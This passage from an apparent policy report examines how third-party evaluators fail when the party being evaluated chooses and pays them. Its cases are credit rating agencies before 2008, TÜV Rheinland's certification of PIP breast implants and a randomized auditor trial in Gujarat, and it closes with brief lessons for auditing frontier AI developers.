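The agencies' models were particularly weak at rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank would pool the lower tranches of many mortgage securities, which were hard to sell, and divide their payments into new tranches. Much of the new security could then get a triple-A rating, on the theory that the original securities were unlikely to fail together.

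A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that theory. Suppose a CDO holds five mortgage bonds, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if at least four fail.

| How the five bonds fail | Chance that any one bond fails | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | about 0.05% |
| Mostly in a housing slump | 10% | about 5.9% |
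| Always together | 10% | 10% |

The middle row is based on a one-in-ten chance of a slump. Each bond has a 73% chance of failing in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise. Someone who examined each bond separately would give it the same rating in all three rows, but the top tranche is more than 100 times as risky in the middle row as in the first. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the CDO models failed because the mortgage securities turned out to be highly correlated.

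When rating agencies share a mistaken assumption, their ratings can all be wrong for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. An investor who buys only bonds rated by two agencies gets little protection if both agencies underestimate the chance of a national fall in house prices.

### Who paid for ratings

Until the early 1970s, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, which is the auditee-pays model with the issuer as the auditee. Cato Institute's *SEC's Other Problem* (2002) attributes the change mainly to cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing ratings. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 also made investors more nervous, so issuers became willing to pay for a rating.

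In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed in most deals, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

Rating agencies have some reason not to inflate ratings, because an agency that does will eventually lose its reputation, and issuers will then have no reason to pay it. The agencies often made this argument. But a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so investors learn slowly whether its rating was accurate, while an issuer unhappy with a rating can take its next deal to another agency immediately.

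### Opinion shopping

An issuer can get an inflated rating without corrupting anyone by asking several agencies for a preliminary view, then paying for and publishing only the most favourable one. Suppose three honest agencies rate the same security, and each is right on average but makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. The highest of the three ratings will be about 0.85 steps too high on average. With two agencies, the higher rating will be about 0.56 steps too high on average, and with one agency the average error is zero.

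The bias grows as the agencies disagree more. If each agency's errors are twice as large, the highest of three ratings is about 1.7 steps too high. Shopping for ratings is therefore most useful to issuers of complicated products, because competent people can easily disagree about them. Ordinary investors also need outside help most with these products.

Pressure on the agencies makes this worse. An agency that regularly loses business to a more generous competitor can see that stricter methods cost it money, and its analysts may start to resolve doubtful points in the issuer's favour without being told to. An issuer that understands an agency's model can also adjust a product until it just qualifies for the desired rating, and the product may then have weaknesses that the model does not detect.

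An issuer can shop for ratings only if it can keep unfavourable ones from being published. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even when the issuer refused to pay. They could do this from public accounts, but to rate mortgage products they needed data that the issuer could withhold. Among CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with shopping, but single-rated tranches may also have differed in other ways.

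A regulator could reduce ratings shopping by making issuers disclose every agency they consulted and every preliminary rating they received. A stronger remedy would be to have someone other than the issuer choose the agency, as in the random assignment of auditors tested in Gujarat.

### Whether competition helps

Because three agencies dominated the market, legislators and investors often argued that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch's growth made it possible to test this. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied American corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where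 Fitch's share rose more.

They measured quality in three ways: whether ratings moved closer to triple-A, how well they matched the interest rates investors demanded, and how well they predicted default. All three measures got worse as Fitch's share increased. When that share rose by about 14 percentage points, roughly one firm in five was rated one step higher. The estimate fell to about one firm in nine, with weaker statistical evidence, when they compared each firm with itself over time and added financial controls.

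More strikingly, speculative ratings became much weaker predictors of default as Fitch's share grew. In one version of the analysis, firms with these ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and the demand for debt in an industry. They also used Fitch's share in 1995 to predict its later growth, which reduces the risk that later events in an industry explain the result. They favor the explanation that competition lowers the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, which gives the agency less reason to protect it.

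Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, examined the same question but controlled differently for unobserved characteristics of each industry. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it does not suggest that competition improved them either.

Neither study covers the mortgage products at the centre of the crisis, and evidence from other markets shows that competition can help. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite a study in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Adding evaluators is therefore risky when the party under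 review chooses among them, but looks safer when the people who rely on the verdict choose.

### Responsibility for the ratings

The agencies' main defence was that a rating is only an opinion. Weill (2010), testifying for Moody's before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, described ratings as opinions about relative creditworthiness, based on assumptions and market conditions that can change. American law gave this defence considerable weight. Senate staff who studied Enron found that the agencies faced little accountability because of regulatory exemptions and the constitutional protection of free speech.

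The defence is partly right, because a careful forecaster will sometimes be wrong, and an agency that had to compensate investors for every default would be selling insurance. But the agencies also benefited from rules that treated their opinions as facts. Those opinions were hard to ignore when they determined how much capital a bank had to hold.

The two largest agencies paid to end government lawsuits over their mortgage ratings. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay almost $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District. Neither admitted breaking the law. Because they settled, these cases did not establish what an agency owes an investor who relies on its rating.

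An Australian court did answer that question. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro created the Rembrandt notes, which were in effect a heavily leveraged bet on the credit of other borrowers, and paid S&P to rate them. S&P rated them triple-A. A financial company, Local Government Financial Services, bought many of the notes and sold them to town and regional councils in New South Wales. Jones Day counts twelve councils in *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), while Greenacre and O'Connor count thirteen in *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*. When the financial crisis began, the notes fell to less than 10% of what the councils had paid.

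In November 2012, in the Bathurst Regional Council case, Justice Jagot ruled for the councils against the seller, ABN Amro, and S&P. She found that S&P owed investors a duty of care and had breached it. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld her decision in 2014. According to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*, S&P had based its rating only on information from ABN Amro and had allowed the bank to use the rating in its marketing.

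The court could accept that a rating is an opinion and still hold S&P liable. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains that the court took the triple-A rating to mean to investors that S&P believed the notes' capacity to pay was extremely strong, and that it had reached this view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. Neither was true. An expert can therefore be liable for an opinion without guaranteeing that it will prove correct. This seems a fair rule for any paid evaluator who knows that strangers will rely on its work.

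The ruling has limits. S&P was hired so that its rating could reach investors, the product was extremely complex, and the councils could not realistically assess it themselves. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that a similar claim would be much harder for sophisticated investors or simpler products. Courts have faced a related question about product certifiers, whose liability to the public depends on what they undertook to check.

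### What Dodd-Frank changed

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and replace them with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC took ratings out of the net capital rule in 2013 and out of the money market fund rule in 2015. Investors and brokers could still read ratings, but they had to judge risk themselves.

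This removes the legal permission that came with a rating, but it does not make anyone better at judging credit. A small fund without analysts may still follow the agencies' ratings and write a memo explaining why. The market also remains concentrated. In March 2024 there were ten recognised agencies, and the three largest earned 91% of the revenue. That figure does not measure how much investors rely on them, but it suggests that few issuers saw a reason to use another agency.

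The other remedy was to expose rating agencies to liability. A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement, and an expert who agrees to be quoted in it can be liable for serious errors in the quoted material. Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised agencies. Section 939G of Dodd-Frank repealed that exemption, as Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains, so an issuer now needed an agency's consent to include its rating.

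The agencies refused to consent. This created an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans or mortgages. If the sale of such a security depended on getting a certain rating, another SEC rule required the issuer to disclose that rating, which it could not lawfully do without the agencies' consent. Ford's finance company had to halt a planned sale when S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withheld their ratings from offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

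On 22 July 2010, the day the change took effect, the SEC's staff allowed issuers to leave ratings out of their registration statements for six months, as Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*. The staff did this through a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement against a company that breaks a particular rule. Ford went ahead with its sale. In November the staff extended the relief indefinitely. An industry representative quoted in Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* said the whole public market for these securities would otherwise have closed in late January.

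The attorney general of Massachusetts objected to both letters. Hamilton (2011), a securities-law blogger, reports the argument that the SEC had other ways to reopen the market, including recognising new agencies willing to accept liability. Recognising new agencies was probably impossible in July, because a new agency needs data, staff and investors who trust it. The argument was much stronger against the indefinite extension, since a relief period with a firm end date would have given competitors a reason to enter and the established agencies a reason to negotiate.

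The agencies could refuse because issuers had no other agencies to turn to and the SEC was unwilling to let the market stay closed. Under the SEC's relief, a rating could still be a condition of a sale, but the issuer no longer had to quote it in the one document that would have made the agency liable. Frontier AI also has very few qualified evaluators, so a law that suddenly exposed them to liability could meet the same refusal. Lawmakers would be in a stronger position if they limited liability to careless work and helped more evaluators qualify before the law took effect.

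## Breast implants: what a certifier owes to the people who rely on it

The Australian councils won damages from S&P partly because they could not realistically assess the Rembrandt notes themselves. A woman with a breast implant depends on others even more, since neither she nor her surgeon can see which gel it contains. In the European Union (EU), both rely on a certifier that the manufacturer has chosen. When a French manufacturer turned out to have cheated for years, courts in France and Germany had to decide what its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, owed to patients it had never met.

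### How an implant reaches the market

A manufacturer may sell a medical device in the EU only with a CE mark, which declares that the device meets EU requirements. Riskier devices also need a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to check products against EU law (the EU's AI Act also gives such bodies a role). The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as in other arrangements where the audited company pays its auditor, but the certificate allows sale throughout the EU.

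Breast implants have belonged to the highest risk class since September 2003. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes the usual procedure for such devices under the law then in force, Directive 93/42:

1. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, the written procedures that should make every device match the approved design. This includes a visit to the factory.
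2. It examines a dossier on the product's design and certifies the design if it meets the requirements.
3. It inspects the manufacturer periodically to confirm that it still follows the approved system.

The notified body could also visit without warning, order tests and demand any information it needed. If a manufacturer stopped meeting the requirements and did not correct the problem, the notified body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. But it did not have to open an implant and analyse the gel at any step.

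### What TÜV Rheinland checked

The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), was based in southern France. TÜV first approved its quality system in October 1997. In February 2004 PIP submitted the design dossier for its silicone implants, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil, and TÜV certified the design 19 days later. By then PIP had been using a cheap industrial silicone in many of its implants for more than a year. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

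TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German courts counted eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of which TÜV had announced in advance. When PIP's employees learned an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel and deleted records of its purchase from the company's computers.

However, PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, though it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004.

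An auditor could have spotted the problem using simple arithmetic. The gel a factory uses in a year equals its purchases plus any reduction in its stock. If each implant held 300 grams, a hypothetical but realistic figure, 20,000 implants would need six tonnes of gel. With no purchases, all six tonnes would have had to come from stock, which was hard to believe after two years of falling orders.

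TÜV argued that this check was more complicated than it sounds, because its auditors would have had to separate one gel from seven other NuSil silicones, count only the relevant implants, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. That would be a good defence for missing a 10% shortfall in purchases, but it is much less convincing when there were no purchases at all.

The auditors found other problems, including recurring faults in sterilisation and complaint handling. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Paris appeal court found that the auditors had played down these faults and recommended keeping the certificate. Most of the auditors came from TÜV's French subsidiary, which had grown increasingly close to PIP. The subsidiary also managed PIP's commercial relations with the German notified body and set that body's fee.

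The fraud came to light after doctors noticed unusually high rupture rates. On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from AFSSAPS, the French health products agency, visited PIP and found that many implants contained an unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The Local reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries are believed to have received the faulty implants. In France, more than 18,000 women have had theirs removed.

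### What surgeons and patients took the mark to mean

TÜV maintains that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. This is a fair description of most of what the directive required, but surgeons understood the CE mark differently. Mario Ceravolo, of an Italian association of aesthetic doctors, said in DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013), "We were tricked by a product that carried the CE label." A representative of French plastic surgeons later told Le Quotidien du Médecin that many organisations were responsible for guaranteeing the quality of the products surgeons use. Both had an interest in shifting blame away from their profession, but a surgeon cannot analyse the contents of every implant before an operation.

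The CE mark also influenced people in countries where it had no legal force. TÜV argued that the mark exists only to let goods circulate in Europe and that other countries make their own decisions about imports. The Cour de cassation nevertheless upheld a finding that the mark inspires trust among users outside the EU, so women there could claim compensation too. Contracts with PIP's exclusive distributors listed the mark as a feature of the product. After AFSSAPS warned that the implants broke EU rules, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued alerts, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop selling, which suggests that they had also been relying on Europe's checks.

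### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV had a contract only with PIP and that certification served to meet the conditions for selling a device, not to protect patients. It feared that extending the contract to strangers would make TÜV's liability unlimited. It also considered announced visits sufficient unless something had aroused suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court in Luxembourg what the directive required.

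In February 2017, in case C-219/15, the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but thought their duties would be "a dead letter" if they could ignore such evidence.

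The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device, rejecting the German appeal court's view of what certification is for. That purpose did not by itself give patients a right to compensation under the directive, and neither did the directive's requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance. National law decides when a careless certifier must pay, but it may not treat patients' claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

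### How the national courts applied it

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no evidence that should have alerted TÜV. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the court held that German law can make a notified body liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

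The French courts changed direction more than once.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable to about 1,700 women and several distributors |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, second case | TÜV liable; provisional payments of €3,000 each to more than 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling and sends the first case to Paris |
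| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable in the second case, but more than 6,200 women lose for lack of evidence |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable in the first case, from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms TÜV's fault in both cases; sends disputes over dates to Lyon |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | Final awards to 371 women |

TÜV paid the women €5.8 million in provisional compensation after the first ruling, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that they had to repay it when TÜV won in 2015.

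The dispute over dates also affects who can claim. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors could not have seen the missing purchases of 2004 before November of that year. The Paris court had held TÜV responsible only from September 2006, although it had found earlier warning signs in the purchase records. A woman who received her implants in 2005 would fall within the Aix court's period but outside the Paris court's.

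Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 as confirming that the certifier could be liable. The news agency EFE reported that the awards of January 2026 ranged from €6,000 to €47,000 and that 341 of the 371 women were British. The victims' lawyer expected more decisions over the following two years.

The German and French courts disagreed partly because they worked from different facts. In Schmitt's case, the German courts found that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, so it could not have noticed the missing gel. The French courts had evidence from the criminal investigation, in which auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The French courts therefore concluded that TÜV had looked at the purchasing records and failed to act on them.

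Under the Schmitt rule, a certifier has to investigate further only when it has evidence of a problem, so one that checks very little will rarely have to do more. On the German version of the facts, TÜV was in a better legal position because it had checked less. National courts can limit this weakness by requiring ordinary diligence, but a certifier also needs a minimum set of checks that it cannot skip.

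### Should a deceived certifier pay?

TÜV called PIP's fraud "undetectable", as quoted in AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). The French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. Being deceived does not rule out negligence on TÜV's part.

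The size of the potential damages is a more serious worry. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). At that average, damages would total about €331 million for 20,000 women and about €5 billion for all 300,000. Many of them will never claim or would not qualify, but no certifier could easily insure against several frauds on this scale. Some might stop certifying risky devices, much as the rating agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted when the law exposed them to liability.

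But the French courts held TÜV liable only for failing to follow up on warning signs it already had. They did not require it to guarantee PIP's honesty, so a certifier that does follow up should not have to pay damages even if the fraud succeeds. The Aix court noted that simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was filling its implants with something else.

A rough calculation shows why such checks are worth requiring. Suppose that in any year one manufacturer in 10,000 is committing a fraud that will cause €331 million of harm, and that comparing purchases with output costs €2,000 per manufacturer. If the comparison prevented the harm in only one case in ten, it would prevent an average of €3,310 of harm per manufacturer checked. But the certifier pays for the check and may lose a client by being strict, while patients get most of the benefit. Liability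 gives the certifier a financial reason to do the check anyway.

Hindsight can bias judgments about liability, because judges already know which clue mattered. TÜV argued that PIP's reported rupture rate was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. These figures are a good reason not to blame TÜV for missing a pattern in the ruptures, but they do not excuse its failure to react to the purchase records.

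On balance, the French approach is better. It does not punish certifiers for honest mistakes, but it lets patients sue when a certifier ignores an obvious warning. Legislators could make the cost of liability more predictable by specifying the minimum checks and creating a fund for losses beyond what certifiers can insure.

### The manufacturer and the authorities

PIP was the main culprit, and the EU court stressed that the manufacturer is primarily responsible for meeting the requirements. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. But PIP was bankrupt, so the women had to seek compensation elsewhere. PIP's insurer, Allianz, said PIP had deceived it too and that the authorities had forced it to provide cover. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Toulon court nevertheless refused to cancel the policies.

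Public authorities had some warning signs. The United States refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants in May 2000. France suspended them that December, then let them back on the market in April 2001 after PIP supplied documents. British officials told their German counterparts about ruptures, and in 2007 the German authority that oversees notified bodies asked TÜV about slow handling of incident reports.

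TÜV said nobody had told it of the American decision and that the law did not entitle it to receive incident reports. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle these points, because the purchase records were enough to establish fault. But if TÜV was right, certifiers were expected to act on evidence that public authorities did not have to share with them.

### Unannounced audits and stricter supervision

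In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. At least two auditors should carry out each visit, and they should check a recently made device against its approved design. The Commission also recommended comparing purchases of crucial materials with the number of finished devices, the check that would have exposed PIP.

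A binding regulation from the same month dealt with the authorities that designate notified bodies. Previously, each country largely decided for itself whether a notified body was competent, though the certificates were valid everywhere. A lenient authority could therefore put patients in other countries at risk. The regulation introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body alongside the national authority.

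The recommendation on unannounced audits was not binding, and the Schmitt judgment held that the old directive did not generally require them. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether notified bodies still had to carry them out.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, settled the question by requiring surveillance audits every year and an unannounced audit, with tests on a sample of devices, at least once every five years. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For the highest-risk devices, surveillance includes tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantities of those materials with the number of devices produced. Manufacturers still choose and pay their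 notified body, but opinion shopping is harder because they cannot apply to two at once and must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused.

The interval between unannounced visits makes a considerable difference. PIP's fraud lasted about seven years and five months, long enough for at least two visits if they took place at least every three years, but possibly only one if they took place every five. If each visit independently had a 70% chance of exposing the fraud, two would have caught it with 91% probability, compared with 70% for one. The Paris appeal court thought that a single surprise visit in September 2006 would certainly have uncovered it, because employees would have had no time to hide the gel.

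There is little evidence that the reforms prevent fraud, partly because cases like PIP's are rare and can stay hidden for years. In October 2023 the independent French medical journal Prescrire still considered CE marking insufficient protection and expected the stronger powers of 2017 to take several years to have an effect.

The drawbacks appeared sooner. Notified bodies had to qualify again under the new regulation, and there were too few of them to reassess all existing devices in time. In March 2023, fearing shortages, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for many others. Until then, manufacturers that meet certain conditions can keep selling devices certified under the directive that had governed PIP.

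## The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

After the PIP scandal, the EU gave certifiers more to check but still let manufacturers choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which half of the polluting factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The researchers had independent teams measure the pollution again so they could tell which audit reports were accurate.

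### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

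The system was strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

The prices suggested that auditors were skipping much of the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Investors had trusted misleading triple-A ratings, but in Gujarat the auditors, the plants and the board all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. The board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, and the audits required by law gave it very little information it could use.

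### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Fixed pay from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The money came from funds raised for the study.
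3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same places and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

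Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not expect it, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of auditors under both systems. From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups.

### What the independent measurements showed

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were.

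The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If plants had aimed for that range to save money on pollution control, or officials had set the limit where most plants could just meet it, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures that passed without attracting attention. Very clean plants may have suffered too, because auditors reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found.

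Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. Plants also knew when their auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But plants knew the audit date under both systems, so advance notice does not easily explain why the new rules made such a difference.

The following table covers eight air and water pollutants. The figures are approximate and come from the study's regression estimates.

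| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Excess compliance in auditors' reports | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

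In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers could therefore compare each firm's reports under the two systems, to check that the new rules hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. In the smaller set of readings that also had back-checks, the same firms were more accurate under the new rules, but that difference could have been due to chance.

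### Whether plants polluted less

Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The research network J-PAL puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

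The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported accurately. The board usually sent a letter or a citation to a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to leave them uncapped, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

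The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit. He or she called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline" and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The criticism is fair about the direction of the result, but the board could not have known from common sense how many reports were false, or whether plants would pollute less in response to better ones.

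### What the trial cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. We therefore can't tell from the trial how much of the 80% fall came from random assignment, pay or back-checks.

Theory gives good reason to think that the parts depend on each other. If the board had only raised pay, auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. If it had only added back-checks, plants could still have looked for lenient auditors. Random assignment would prevent that, but if the plant still negotiated the fee, it might pay too little for proper measurements.

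The bonus is easier to study because it began a year later. Under the new rules, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second year. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that an audit firm's reports on control plants became more accurate when one of its plants had recently had a back-check, perhaps because the firm realised that someone might check the control plants too.

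These gaps matter because Gujarat did not adopt the whole package. 3ie helped fund the trial, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The High Court also had to agree, so the changes began only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a set fee. But by 2019 the board had still not introduced independent checks at the plants, and its officials examined the reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. 3ie thinks a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission.

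J-PAL is generous in describing the 2015 policy as a statewide expansion of the tested reforms, because the trial offers no direct evidence that assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor who never takes a sample can still collect the fee, and a plant can still offer a bribe once it learns which auditor it has.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but did not adopt them, partly because they had no system of outside auditors. India's national Environment Audit Rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They also provide for random assignment of auditors, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains, and are meant to supplement regulators' own monitoring.

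### Who does the audit

The Gujarat trial changed auditors' incentives but gives little evidence about which people make good auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied this question in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using audits of factories that supply international brands. These audits look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations, but they can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits.

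Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. An average audit recorded about 6.5 violations. The number varied with the composition of the team and with who paid:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
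| Seven more training courses for the best-trained member | about one more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | about 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference, which suggests that audit training is more useful than general education.

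The study is observational, so it cannot prove that these features caused the differences. Short and colleagues reduced the risk of error by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for the fact that later audits usually find fewer problems. The company said that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which also makes bias less likely. But nobody reinspected the factories to establish the true number of violations, so a team that records more of them may be more thorough, or it may cite trivial ones that another team would reasonably ignore.

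The result on repeat visits gives no direct support to replacing part of an embedded evaluation team to combine fresh eyes with experience, because Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before. The effect was also small, and an evaluator who has to relearn a developer's systems could easily miss more than 4% of the problems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, for whom they think assignments longer than a year may be better. For a frontier developer, a stable team with a separate back-checker seems preferable to frequent rotation.

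### How far this carries to AI

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) both propose taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers. *Outsider Oversight* favours having a regulator select the auditor and a central fund pay for the work. The Gujarat trial supports their concern, since it shows how unreliable reports can become when the audited party controls the auditor's income. But the 80% figure should not be applied to AI, because auditors in Gujarat were apparently inventing data and there is no evidence that the main AI evaluators do this.

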